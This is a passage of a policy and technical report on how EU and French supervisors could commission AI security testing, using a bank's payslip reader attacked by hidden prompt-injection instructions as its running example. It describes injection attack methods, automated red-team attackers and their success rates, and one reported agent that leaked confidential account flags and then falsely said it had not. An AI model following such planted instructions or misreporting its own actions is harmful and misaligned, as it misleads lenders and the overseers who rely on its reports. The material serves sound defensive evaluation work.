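Article 84 of the AI Act requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures", whose support national authorities could use directly. The EU's general law on market surveillance tasks these structures with testing products at the request of authorities or the Commission and developing new methods of analysis. Article 84 also requires them to give independent technical or scientific advice to the Commission, market surveillance authorities and the AI Board, where the member states coordinate.

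For a small member state, this could be the only realistic way to get a demanding test done. The Maltese or Estonian supervisor of a similar bank could send its question to a laboratory that has already tested a dozen document readers. Two supervisors that used the same laboratory would also get comparable results. According to ActuIA, in late 2024 France was coordinating the only project to prepare such facilities. Article 84 does not specify how fast a structure must answer or whose request comes first, so a supervisor should settle both points before relying on one.

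The second form of support is an EU evaluation capacity for AI models, which must cover cybersecurity. The European Commission expects it to be operational in 2027 (*Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The reason for it is that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. According to the full plan, the capacity will evaluate what models can do and whether providers' safeguards work, and will give early warning of risks it identifies. It will not be a conformity assessment body.

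The new capacity is meant to support the AI Office's regulatory work while also giving providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk a European option for independent evaluation. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, these providers must also use qualified independent evaluators and pass any available reports to the AI Office. A provider that wants a lenient evaluator can go elsewhere, which puts some pressure on the new capacity to be lenient too. The Commission's planned criteria for outside evaluators could limit this pressure if they apply to every evaluator a provider might choose. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the AI Office has already held on qualifications and independence.

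The plan also includes a secure testing platform, which is separate from the evaluation capacity. Organisations will use it to test how well AI helps them defend their own networks, bringing their own model access and paying their own costs, so it is of no use to a supervisor investigating a bank.

### Which French authorities are in charge

France had to designate its authorities by 2 August 2025. On 9 September 2025 DGE, the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, published a draft list of seventeen, all existing bodies. According to *EU AI Act Implementation*, an analysis on AI-Regulation.com, three of them would oversee most uses of AI: CNIL with 15 use cases, the consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate DGCCRF with 14, and Arcom with 7. The other fourteen would have between one and three each. DGCCRF and Arcom would almost always share their use cases with at least one other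 authority.

Most companies would therefore deal with a regulator they already know, which is sensible. The arrangement is weaker when two authorities can both investigate a system, because each may wait for the other to pay for the test, or both may ask the company for access in the same month. The draft makes DGE responsible for strategic coordination and DGCCRF for operational coordination. DGE would also represent France on the AI Board.

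None of this has become law, and the seventeen designations remain a plan until Parliament passes a law that includes them. Arcep, the telecoms regulator, reviewed a draft bill in 2025 that contained an article on applying the AI Act, but the government removed the designations before the bill reached Parliament. The 2025 bill had still not passed in December 2026, when actuEL Direction juridique's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain* reported a new one with 52 articles, which covers the AI Act among many other subjects. The official file, Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*, dates the new bill to 25 November 2026.

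Under the draft, ANSSI and PEReN would pool their technical expertise to give all the authorities equal access to specialists and to compensate for tight budgets and difficult recruitment. The authorities would have no enforceable claim to this help, so none could insist on a test by a given date, and seventeen authorities would compete for the same people. ACPR, which is counting on such help for its audit method, would do better to sign its own agreement now, as Arcom did with Inria. The agreement could reserve a number of working days each year and name the person who decides between conflicting requests.

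### The British, American and German institutes

| Institute | Legal basis | Access to models | Staff and money | Duty to regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of the technology ministry, with no statute of its own | Agreements with companies | Over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year (2025) | None in law; it advises the government |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Part of the standards agency NIST, which does not regulate | Voluntary agreements; downloads of open models | Up to $10 million from Congress for fiscal year 2024 | None in law |
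| Germany's planned institute | Decision of the National Security Council (2026) | One of its two parent bodies is due to enforce the AI Act | People and resources from two existing agencies | Advice to policymakers and public authorities |
| INESIA | Joint steering of existing bodies | Through its members | Its members' own staff | Supporting regulation is one of its missions |

The British institute has far more money than the others for which figures exist, and it has tested several leading models before their release. But Britain has no general AI law, so a financial regulator in London that wanted a bank's system tested would depend on the institute's goodwill. The American center began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025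 and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. That role may not reassure a regulator that needs an adversarial test, even if it reassures companies.

Germany has chosen a different structure. According to Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security* (2026), the institute will start without premises of its own and draw on the Federal Network Agency and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). It will study attacks on AI systems and risks that come from the systems themselves, which is closer to what the bank's supervisor needs than most of INESIA's published work. The Federal Network Agency is also due to become Germany's central authority for the AI Act. German testers should therefore find it easy to reach a regulator, but this may make companies reluctant to show them unreleased models.

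*Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024), a report by the think tank Institut Montaigne, proposed that France start with an evaluation centre that brought existing bodies together and later turn it into a statutory authority. With INESIA, France has taken something like the first step. A statute could give the institute its own right of access and a duty to answer regulators. It would also make the institute look more like a regulator to the companies that now cooperate with it voluntarily.

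### One request, from question to decision

Suppose the French bank's supervisor suspects that brokers are hiding instructions in payslips. The supervisor asks LNE, as a member of INESIA, to test the system with advice from ANSSI. The request goes through eight steps.

1. Question. The supervisor asks whether a hidden instruction can raise the recorded income or produce an automatic approval, and attaches its decision rule. It is answerable for asking something relevant. If it only asks whether the system is secure, LNE will have to choose the question itself.

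2. Written mandate. The supervisor and LNE sign a document that states the legal power behind the test, the system and version, the effort (say, 25 working days), the deadline and the price. The supervisor answers for staying within its powers. LNE answers for its competence, and for declaring any paid work for the bank or its vendor. EU law allows member states to let authorities reclaim testing costs from a company that turns out to have broken the rules. LNE should receive the same fee whatever it finds, or it will have a reason to find something.

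3. Level of access. An ordinary customer account would show what a broker can achieve but not why an attack failed. Full access to the model's weights would reveal more but take months to arrange. LNE proposes a middle course, a copy of the whole system with its logs, and the supervisor demands it from the bank. The bank is answerable for the copy matching the live service and confirms this in writing. If its vendor blocks part of the access, the testers record what they could not examine.

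4. Confidentiality terms. Article 78 of the AI Act already obliges everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. The mandate adds who may read the results, where LNE stores them and when it deletes them. It should also say what happens if the testers discover a flaw that affects other banks using the same model. LNE answers for leaks from its own staff, and the supervisor for anything it passes on.

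5. Testing. LNE alone is answerable for the method and for recording every departure from the plan. The supervisor can stop the test but should not suggest individual attacks halfway through, since the bank could then say that the regulator steered the result. If the testers see signs that real applicants are already using the trick, they tell the supervisor the same day.

6. Draft report. An LNE specialist who did not take part in the attacks checks the draft. The report gives the results and their limits, and leaves the question of legality to the supervisor. LNE sends it to the supervisor and the bank at the same time, so that neither can ask for changes before the other has seen it.

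7. The company's reply. EU market surveillance law gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority imposes a measure, except in urgent cases. The bank answers for the truth of what it writes. If it shows that LNE tested an outdated copy, LNE has to correct the report or repeat the test. If it merely considers brokers less skilled than LNE assumed, LNE leaves its findings alone and attaches the objection. A repair made in the meantime belongs in a second test, because the first report describes the version that LNE attacked.

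8. Decision. The supervisor decides, gives its reasons and defends them in court if the bank appeals. It may depart from the report, for example because a clerk would have stopped the false applications, but it has to explain why. LNE's staff may have to testify about their measurements. They should decline to say whether an order was proportionate.

The first mandate takes the most negotiation. For later ones, the supervisor and LNE can reuse most of it and change only the system, the question and the number of days. The supervisor also needs at least one person who can read a test report critically, or step 8 becomes a formality.

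### When findings can lead to penalties

Institutes that study the most advanced models usually depend on companies' consent. A company that consents gets free expert testing and a chance to repair flaws before release. It also takes a risk, because it shows outsiders weaknesses that a regulator might never have found. If the institute passes these findings to an authority that can impose fines, the company's lawyers may well advise it to share less. It could send models later, allow fewer days for testing or keep its engineers out of meetings. Both the institute and the regulator would then know less about dangerous models.

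This argument is based more on incentives than on documented cases, and it applies much more to some systems than to others. The bank cannot withhold its documentation and data from its supervisor, so threatening to end voluntary cooperation would gain it little. Institutes can also download open models and test them without asking permission, as the American center did with the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025. The problem is serious mainly for closed models, especially unreleased ones. The European Commission itself complains that providers of these models decide who gets access, often outside Europe and without disclosing their criteria. It is preparing non-binding guidance on access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, with contingency measures in case a provider or a foreign government withdraws access.

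One response is to split the institute's staff into two teams with separate files and managers, one testing models under voluntary agreements and the other working on regulators' cases. This can work in an organisation with hundreds of testers. In a small one, the same few people understand the newest attacks, and they cannot forget in an investigation what they learned in a voluntary test. Germany would have particular trouble convincing companies that the teams were separate if Federal Network Agency staff tested models one year and investigated providers the next. Even when strict separation works, a regulator may spend months looking for a flaw that the voluntary testing team has already described.

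Another option is to give the regulator a legal right of access, so that it does not need the company's consent. The AI Office has this right for general-purpose models, and the threat of using it may lead companies to offer more access voluntarily. But it is easier to compel a company to open an interface than to compel it to be helpful. The company can supply only what the decision lists, answer questions through its lawyers and leave the testers to work out why their requests fail. "Embedded evaluation", the closest form of access, would be especially hard to force. Outside evaluators would work within the provider for an extended period, with employee-like access to its internal models, staff and documents. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office invites experts to a workshop on this method in January 2027.

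The third possibility is to agree in advance on what the institute will share. The institute might keep ordinary weaknesses between itself and the company for 60 days while the company repairs them, but report signs of serious danger to the public to the regulator immediately. Companies could then plan for the risk. Findings near the boundary between these categories are harder to handle, because the institute has to judge how serious they are while the company argues that they are minor. The institute may also be unable to keep findings confidential if a court or another authority has the power to demand the file. Much is still undecided, and the AI Office's questions for its workshop include how to resolve disputes about the scope of an assessment, what evaluators may publish, and on what grounds a provider may delay or redact a report.

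For advanced models, agreed rules backed by a legal power seem best. The rules make early cooperation acceptable to companies, and the power limits what a company can gain by withdrawing. Separate teams are useful if an institute is large enough, but a regulator should not rely on them alone. For the bank's system and other high-risk systems already in use, the supervisor should make testing mandatory. A voluntary test would give the bank a say over the scope, and the supervisor would get little in return.

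### Secret methods and the right to see the evidence

National security bodies steer or staff several of these institutes, and those bodies' best attack techniques may be secret. Suppose ANSSI contributes a classified technique to the bank's test, and it is the only attack that works. The supervisor wants to order a correction, and the bank asks to see how the attack was done.

ANSSI would have good reasons to refuse, because disclosure could reveal the French state's capabilities and a leaked technique might work against every bank that uses the same model. The Commission has a milder version of the problem, since it is tendering for evaluation tools that stay private to it, presumably to keep providers from training their models to pass the tests.

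The bank has equally good reasons to want the altered documents and the logs. Without them, it cannot check whether the testers made a mistake and may not know what to repair, and a judge would have to take the authority's word. EU market surveillance law requires an authority to state the exact grounds for its order. In *ZZ* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that a man whom Britain had refused to admit on security grounds had to be told at least the essence of those grounds, even if the state could withhold some of the evidence. That case was about entry to a country, so it applies to an order against a bank only by analogy, but a court would probably start from a similar principle.

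One compromise is for the supervisor to give the bank the altered payslips and the recorded incomes but withhold the tool that altered the payslips, although a good engineer might reconstruct the technique from them. The supervisor could also show the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance, but the lawyer could not discuss it with the bank's engineers, who are the people most likely to spot an error. Or it could ask a court-appointed expert to repeat the attack in private. That would protect the secret and give the judge an independent opinion, but few experts have both the clearance and the necessary skill.

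It is better to settle the matter in the mandate. The testers could agree that, in any test that might lead to an order, they will use only methods they are prepared to show the bank. If a secret technique reveals a flaw, ANSSI can tell the supervisor where to look, and LNE can try to reproduce the failure with known methods. Sometimes LNE will fail, leaving the supervisor with a warning that it cannot easily use in court. The supervisor might then have to persuade the bank to add a safeguard voluntarily. That is a real drawback, but an order that is overturned on appeal would also leave the flaw in place, and would make the next bank less willing to cooperate.

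### Signs that an arrangement is failing

Most arrangements will probably fail without obvious signs, with both sides still holding meetings and publishing reports. A simple log makes such a failure easier to see. For each request, it records the date, the access the testers asked for and received, the date of the report, and what the regulator did with it.

Delay is the easiest warning sign to spot. If the institute regularly reports after the regulator's deadline, the regulator will start deciding without it. The institute's access may also shrink from one test to the next, for example from a copy of the system with logs to a customer account, without anyone recording a refusal. This usually means the company has learned that nobody will insist on fuller access.

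Another bad sign is a regulator that has never questioned a result or asked for a second test. Some agreement is natural, but a regulator that agrees with every report has probably stopped exercising its own judgement. If the regulator keeps receiving reports but never mentions them in its decisions, that suggests the institute is choosing the questions or the regulator cannot understand the answers. An outsider could check the regulator's understanding by asking its staff to explain a recent report without the testers in the room.

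Factual corrections are normal after a company replies to a draft. But if the wording becomes milder each time while the numbers stay the same, the institute may be protecting its access to the company's next model. To check for this, the regulator can keep the draft and final versions and ask the institute to explain every change.

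## Choosing, checking and handing over evaluation tools

LNE has 25 working days to find out whether a hidden instruction can change what the bank's system records. Its staff could upload a few dozen altered payslips by hand in that time. To test hundreds and record each one the same way, they need an evaluation tool, and the supervisor needs some reason to trust the figure it produces.

### The parts of an evaluation tool

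An evaluation tool has four parts. The library holds the test cases. For the bank, each case consists of a clean payslip, an altered version of it and the income the system should record. The harness is the program that runs the cases. It uploads each document to the copy of the bank's system, waits for the result and resets the copy before the next case. The grader checks whether the attack succeeded, and the log records each input, output and grade.

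The grader can be a fixed rule, a person or another language model. A fixed rule is enough for the supervisor's main question, because it only has to compare the income in the database with the figure on the payslip. But if a hidden instruction makes the reader add a flattering note for the clerk, a person or a language model has to judge whether the note is misleading. A language model can do this for thousands of notes. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators weigh language-model graders against fixed rules and check them against human judgement on a representative sample. NAAIMES is the current name of the international network of institutes that INESIA joined.

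LNE's grader should read the bank's database and ignore the language model's own account of what it did, because that account can be false. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that told a customer about confidential risk flags on the customer's account, then reported that it had not revealed them. A grader that read only the final report would have passed the agent.

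Besides the model's version and settings, the log should include all inputs and outputs, the model's provider, the exact version of the test code and a separate record of the grader's verdicts, as NAAIMES recommends. If the bank disputes a result and LNE has kept only a table of successes and failures, nobody can settle the dispute without repeating the test.

### What the available tools can show

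The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) created Inspect, a free, open-source framework for testing language models. UK AISI's *Inspect* describes three main components: datasets of inputs and expected answers, "solvers" that put the inputs to the model, and "scorers" that grade the results. Inspect can also run agents (models that use other software) inside closed environments where they can do no damage. UK AISI now develops it with Meridian Labs and offers over 200 ready-made evaluations. Many of these measure abilities such as coding or reasoning, so the supervisor can't use them to assess the bank's defences. Inspect is more useful here as a harness to which LNE can add its own payslips and grading rule.

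Dioptra, from the American standards agency NIST, is a testbed for measuring how much attacks such as evasion and poisoning reduce a machine-learning model's accuracy. A tester can repeat an attack at increasing strength, with and without a defence, and compare the results. These tests suit the bank's scoring model better than its document reader. NIST released version 1.0 in July 2024, so a supervisor should check which of Dioptra's attacks are still current before using it.

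Singapore's Moonshot combines ready-made benchmarks with tools for manually attacking a language-model application. Singapore's institute has used it for large international tests, and in July 2026 NAAIMES still listed it and Inspect as suitable frameworks. A quick run of either tool's public injection tests could show that the bank's language model is easily fooled. A good result would be weaker evidence that the model resists injection, since the bank's vendor may have trained the model on them.

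In France, the supervisor is more likely to get a service than a finished program. LNE has its own test facilities and staff who can design an evaluation for a specific system. PEReN's main contribution to security testing is PANAME, a joint project on leaks of personal data. PANAME's software could help show whether an outsider can recover details of the bank's earlier customers, but it was not designed to test hidden instructions in payslips.

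For the payslip question, LNE would probably do best to write the test cases itself and run them on Inspect. INESIA advises evaluators with limited resources to decide first which results would change the next step, then begin with a light test (summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). Testing ten crude hidden instructions would take a morning. If three of them produce loan approvals, the supervisor may already have enough evidence for an order.

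### The third joint testing exercise

In its third joint exercise, the network tried methods for testing agents. It published the results in July 2025, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They were more interested in how test design affects results than in ranking models.

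The first part dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages on Moonshot, with simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. Others were harmless requests, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, much like the bank's payslips. A third group were harmless requests that an agent could easily carry out in an unsafe way. Two models acted as agents and two others as graders. People who knew each language graded the same runs separately.

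Human graders judged one agent's behaviour acceptable in about 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's in 14% to 35%. Each combination of model and language had only one run, so small differences between languages mean little. The Canadian team found that when a harmless request led to a hidden instruction, both agents looked safer in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at following the hidden instruction and often failed to operate the tools. A document reader that cannot read French payslips properly would also resist every attack, so LNE needs an unaltered version of each altered payslip for comparison.

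For the second part, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open models hacking puzzles from two public collections, Cybench and Intercode. These puzzles test how well a model could help attackers, not how secure a system is, but the lessons about method apply to both. The teams ran each puzzle ten times and changed one setting at a time.

The choice of puzzles affected the results more than any setting did. In the baseline runs for one comparison, model E solved about 68% of the Intercode puzzles and 11% of the Cybench puzzles. Removing one of the agents' programming tools or rewording the instructions had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis. Raising the limit on how much text the models could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments) led to almost no extra successes.

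Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, affected the two models differently. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39%, while model F's hardly changed. F's other settings already limited the randomness. The closing summary in Seah and colleagues attributes the decline to F. This is evidently a mistake, since the detailed analysis repeatedly names E. A regulator that read only the summary would choose the wrong setting for both models.

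Some attempts failed because of faults in the test environment, not because of the models' abilities. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of model E's failed attempts and 40% of model F's. In one puzzle, the instructions mentioned a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and that error alone made four of ten attempts fail. The percentages are only a rough guide, because keyword searches produce false alarms and a better model might have worked around most of the faults. Such faults make a model look weak in a test of hacking ability, but they would make the defences look strong in a test of the bank's system, because an attack that never reached the document reader would count as a failed attack.

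### Why two laboratories get different results

The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) acknowledges that small changes in evaluation design can significantly affect results. Baek and colleagues tested this more directly. In 2026, the Singaporean and Korean institutes examined whether agents mishandle sensitive data in ordinary work, with no attacker involved. Each institute built its own harness, but both ran the same 12 office and customer-service tasks on the same three models, with the same grading criteria and the same model as grader.

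On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the best model was fully correct and fully safe in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore (58.3%) and 21 of 60 in Korea (35.0%). Almost all of the gap came from how often the agent completed its job correctly. It handled the data safely in all 60 runs in Singapore and in 59 in Korea. For the other two models, the share of fully safe runs on these tasks also differed by less than eight percentage points between the two laboratories. A supervisor could therefore have relied on either laboratory's safety result for the best model on these tasks, but not on either's combined score for correctness and safety.

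The institutes did not isolate the cause, but several differences between their setups could explain it. Singapore mostly used imitation tools, while Korea connected some of its agents to live services. Both laboratories had another language model play the customer, but in Korea the agent had to call a special tool to ask it a question. The institutes also set different limits on the length of a run. Singapore's limit cut off 17 of its 180 runs on the Korean tasks, and Singapore left those runs out of the results, whereas Korea's limit cut off none.

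LNE can reduce these differences by writing down the settings, how it will treat unfinished runs and what counts as success before the test. It should then ask a second team to repeat part of the work in two ways. First, the team runs LNE's exact package on the same copy of the bank's system to check whether LNE made a mistake in operating it. Then the team repeats the test with its own harness, built from the written method. If the first repetition matches LNE's result and the second does not, the result depends on a choice missing from the written method.

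### Trying the tool on systems with known weaknesses

A second team can make the same error as the first. To find such errors, LNE can build reference systems whose weaknesses it already knows and run the tool on them before using it on the bank's copy.

LNE might test the tool on three versions of a simple payslip reader. The first follows every hidden instruction, so the tool should report that almost every attack succeeds. The second cannot follow any, because it ignores the payslip and takes the income from a separate, trusted file. If the tool reports successful attacks on this version, the grader is probably faulty. The third has a weakness LNE planted, such as following hidden instructions only if they are in the document's footer. If the tool finds nothing, the library probably lacks footer attacks or the harness is cutting off the bottom of each page.

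A planted weakness is usually easier to detect than a natural one, so a tool that passes may miss subtler flaws in the bank's system. The check is still worthwhile because it is quick and LNE can repeat it after every change to the software.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Even a fairly good grader can badly distort a low attack success rate. Suppose the true rate is 2%. The grader recognises 90% of the attacks that really succeed, but it also wrongly flags 5% of those that fail. In 1,000 attempts, 20 attacks succeed and the grader catches 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 failures. The report will therefore show 67 successes, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate:

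measured rate = (0.90 × 0.02) + (0.05 × 0.98) = 0.067

If LNE knows the grader's two error rates, it can work backwards:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

true rate = (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.017 ÷ 0.85 = 0.02

The correction recovers the 2%, but when successful attacks are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the result a lot. If LNE believed the false-alarm rate was 4%, the formula would give 3.1%, and at 6% it would give 0.8%. At 7%, the result would be negative, which is impossible, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

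It is often better for people to check every case the grader flags. Here they would read 67 records, discard the 49 false alarms and keep 18 real successes. Dividing 18 by the detection rate of 0.90 gives 20 successes in 1,000 attempts, which is again 2%. LNE then no longer needs the false-alarm rate, but it still needs to know what share of successes the grader misses. A random sample of the bank's results would contain too few successes to measure that well, so LNE can use the weak reference reader to produce plenty of them. Those successes should resemble the ones the bank's system would produce, or they may be easier for the grader to detect.

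A single figure for how often the grader agrees with people can mislead supervisors. In the example, the grader is right in 94.9% of the 1,000 cases. A grader that called every attack a failure would be right in 98%, even though it would never detect a successful one. LNE should therefore report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

In the third joint exercise, Seah and colleagues found that one of the two grading models disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The models were usually too lenient. Sometimes an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as a failure, but some of the graders counted it as a pass.

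In the later test by Singapore and Korea, the grader agreed with people on 99.3% of individual criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. Agreement was probably high partly because the institutes asked narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contained an access key, instead of general ones about sensitive information. Agreement on single criteria is also easier to reach than agreement on a whole task. In Korea's sample, agreement on single criteria ranged from 91.9% for one tested model to 98.5% for another, so LNE cannot assume that error rates it measured on one bank's system will hold for the next.

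### What evaluators agree on

In February 2026, the network published key practices on which its members agree and questions they consider open. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, the agreement covers automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers. The open questions led individual members to do further work on how to test whole systems rather than models, how much evaluators should disclose, and what evaluators should do first when time and money are short.

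In its more detailed guidance of July 2026, the network advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a test. They may adapt their questions to each model to bring out its abilities, but should grade all answers in the same way. They should also use separate cases for adjusting the test and for producing the final result. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests a handful of cases for first experiments, 70% to 80% for adjustment and the rest for the final run. Without this separation, LNE might keep improving its hidden instructions on the same 50 payslips and report a success rate that it could not achieve on new ones.

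The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do, using existing collections of cases. It leaves out what the bank's supervisor needs most, which is adversarial testing of safeguards, tests of agents and the interpretation of results. LNE can adopt the guidance's rules on logs, versions and graders almost unchanged, but the guidance contains no international agreement on how hard testers should attack a document reader or when they should stop.

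### Ways of handing over a tool

| Arrangement | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator runs the software itself | Routine checks of many similar systems | Staff may misread the results or neglect maintenance |
| The institute runs the test as a service | Rare or difficult cases | The regulator learns little and has to wait its turn |
| Both run the test together | First cases and training | It takes more staff, and each side may assume that the other has checked something |

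A banking supervisor could use all three in turn. It would work with LNE on the first bank, then run a simpler version of the tool at other banks to find the worst readers. LNE would handle the difficult cases and any that might end in a penalty. This seems better than giving the supervisor the complete tool before anyone on its staff has seen how a test can go wrong.

The two sides also have to decide who may see the test cases. Publishing the cases lets outsiders find mistakes, but the cases lose their value once developers train models on them. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by the Canadian institute, proposes publishing as much as is safe while holding back part of each collection. It argues that withholding cases reduces the risk substantially only if the proportion withheld is large, since developers can generate similar cases from the ones they have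 seen. It also distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's owner, who may need the details to repair a flaw.

For the payslip test, LNE could publish the method and a few harmless examples, and share the full collection only with the supervisor. LNE would also give the bank the cases its system failed. LNE should then treat those cases as public and write new ones for the next bank.

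Training should include grading by hand. Participants in the third joint exercise hid the grading models' verdicts from the human graders to avoid influencing them, and the same method works in a classroom. Supervisors could judge 50 records from a reference system, compare their verdicts with the grading model's, and discuss every disagreement. They would learn what a successful attack looks like and how often the grading model is wrong.

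Evaluation tools need firm rules on versions because the software changes quickly. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists eleven releases of Inspect between 6 and 31 October. One corrected two scorers that gave a perfect score whenever the expected answer was reduced to an empty string. Another changed the order in which some tests present text and images, with a warning that results might shift on a rerun. That could affect a test that sends the reader a scanned payslip with written instructions. Later that month, the developers fixed a fault that could alter logged inputs and outputs after the event, and another that let an agent's commands go unrecorded.

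A supervisor should therefore use one version of the tool throughout a case and record the version number in the mandate. LNE, which understands the code, should prepare updates between cases, run them on the reference systems and explain any change in the results. The supervisor then decides when to adopt the updates. If LNE finds a serious fault during a case, it should regrade the stored logs with the corrected version and give the bank both sets of results.

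A frozen version of a tool keeps its security flaws. Until late October, for example, Inspect could load files named in a log when someone recalculated the log's scores, which is a risk for a supervisor that opens logs supplied by a company under investigation. The supervisor should run the tool on an isolated machine and install urgent security fixes even in the middle of a case, then run the tool on the reference systems again.

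### How tools fail in a regulator's hands

Leaked test cases are hard to spot because their only visible effect is a better result. A supervisor can check for leaks by randomly dividing the cases into two groups before the first test and holding one group back. If the bank's system later resists 99% of the attacks used before and 85% of those held back, the used cases have probably leaked, or the bank has fixed only the weaknesses it was shown. In either case, the supervisor should rely on the 85% figure.

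A supervisor may also use a tool on systems or documents for which nobody has checked it. If the payslip test works well, the supervisor might try it on an insurer's system for reading medical certificates, or on a bank that accepts documents in several languages. The software will still produce a percentage, but LNE measured the grader's errors only on French payslips. In the third joint exercise, the grading models' results differed from people's most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. NIST complains that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured. LNE should list the tested languages, document types and system designs on the first page of every report, and the supervisor should treat any result outside them as a reason for further testing, not as grounds for an order.

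The most basic mistake a member of staff can make is to see "0 successes in 400 attempts" and close the case. The copy of the bank's system may have been down and returned 400 error messages. In the Korean runs described by Baek and colleagues, one model often failed so early that 19% of the safety criteria on one set of tasks never applied. Before accepting a low success rate, the supervisor's staff should check how many attempts ran to the end and how many clean payslips the system read correctly. They should also read a dozen logs themselves, including some that the grader marked as failed attacks.

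### New methods from Inria's programme

Existing tools will need replacing as attackers change their methods, and Inria's new research programme could produce better ones. Inria runs the programme as the national agency for digital research programmes and, LaLIST reports, presents it as a scientific roadmap for evaluating AI and making it secure. The programme's funding of 13.5 million euros is far less than the British institute spends in a year, though Inria can draw on researchers whom the state already pays.

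The programme could take on problems that a laboratory under contract has no time to solve, such as measuring a grader's errors when successful attacks are extremely rare, or generating new test cases as difficult as the old ones. The work has only just begun, so a supervisor preparing for December 2027 should plan on using existing tools. Research code also tends to lose its maintainer when the funding ends, so LNE or PEReN would have to agree to take over a promising method, try it on reference systems and keep it up to date. It would be sensible to reserve money for that before the research begins.

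## Testing an AI system's security and reporting how certain the result is

LNE has 25 working days, a copy of the bank's system and a tool whose errors it has measured. The testers record the system's exact version and the attacker's goal and access, run known attacks, and then design new ones for this system. They repeat the attacks that work, trace the effect of each on the loan decision, rate the harm and report the results. A team that skips a step can still produce a precise figure, but that figure may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

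### The same model under three attackers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Fable 5.1 reports three tests of how easily hidden instructions can hijack the model while it works on code, using attacks from the security testing company Gray Swan. An attacker using a fixed collection of known attacks had a 0.3% chance of success with 15 attempts per coding scenario. An automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the test scenarios succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts. A stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts and broke 38 of the 40 scenarios at least once.

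The gap is wider than it looks, because 0.3% is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, while the other two figures are percentages of individual attempts that succeeded. The fixed collection also used different scenarios, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the attacker. Anthropic describes the conditions of the two harder tests as deliberately permissive. The attacker could train on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each. A real attacker rarely knows the target so well and risks detection with every attempt.

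Other developers' figures need the same care. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario had an 8.5% chance of success against Astra on a similar collection of 1,810 attacks, down from 27.0% for its predecessor. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content. But OpenAI also uses its automated attacker to train the model, so this figure measures resistance to a kind of attack that the model was trained to resist.

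Fixed collections of attacks also distort comparisons between models. Gray Swan builds its collection from attacks that people devised against particular models, and those models tend to do worse on it than later ones. Anthropic therefore no longer reports results for models that were attacked in the contests that produced the collection. The bank's document reader has never been a target in such a contest, so LNE should expect tests with published attacks to make it look safer than it is.

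### Recording the version, the goal and the access

LNE lists everything that can change the system's behaviour: both models, the instructions the bank gives the document reader, the filters, the tax-notice check and the rules for passing a case to a clerk. The list also has to include any substitute model. In Anthropic's tests, a filter sent some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5.1. The older model answered about 64% of requests in the strongest coding test. Every successful attack came through it, so a tester who recorded only "Fable 5.1" would have attributed those attacks to the wrong model.

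None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging, but the filter selected those requests, and they may have been milder than the others. The attacker had also trained against earlier Claude models, so the older substitute model may have been an easier target.

Settings can change without anyone noticing. Gray Swan discovered that some earlier runs it had labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason at length before answering, because Anthropic's interface had started to switch reasoning on by default. The bank's vendor could change a default in the same way. LNE should therefore check the settings in the logs rather than assume they match its plan. It can also upload the same ten documents every morning and look for unexplained changes in the output.

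The attacker is the dishonest broker described in the supervisor's request, who has an ordinary customer account and wants an automatic approval. LNE also counts how often a false income ends up in the database, because this is a step towards approval and happens more often.

Unlike the broker, LNE's testers can read the system's logs and find out within minutes why an attack failed. A broker might need months of trial and error to learn this. The shortcut makes sense in a 25-day test, but the report has to mention it, because the bank may object that no broker has such access.

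### What 300 failed attacks show

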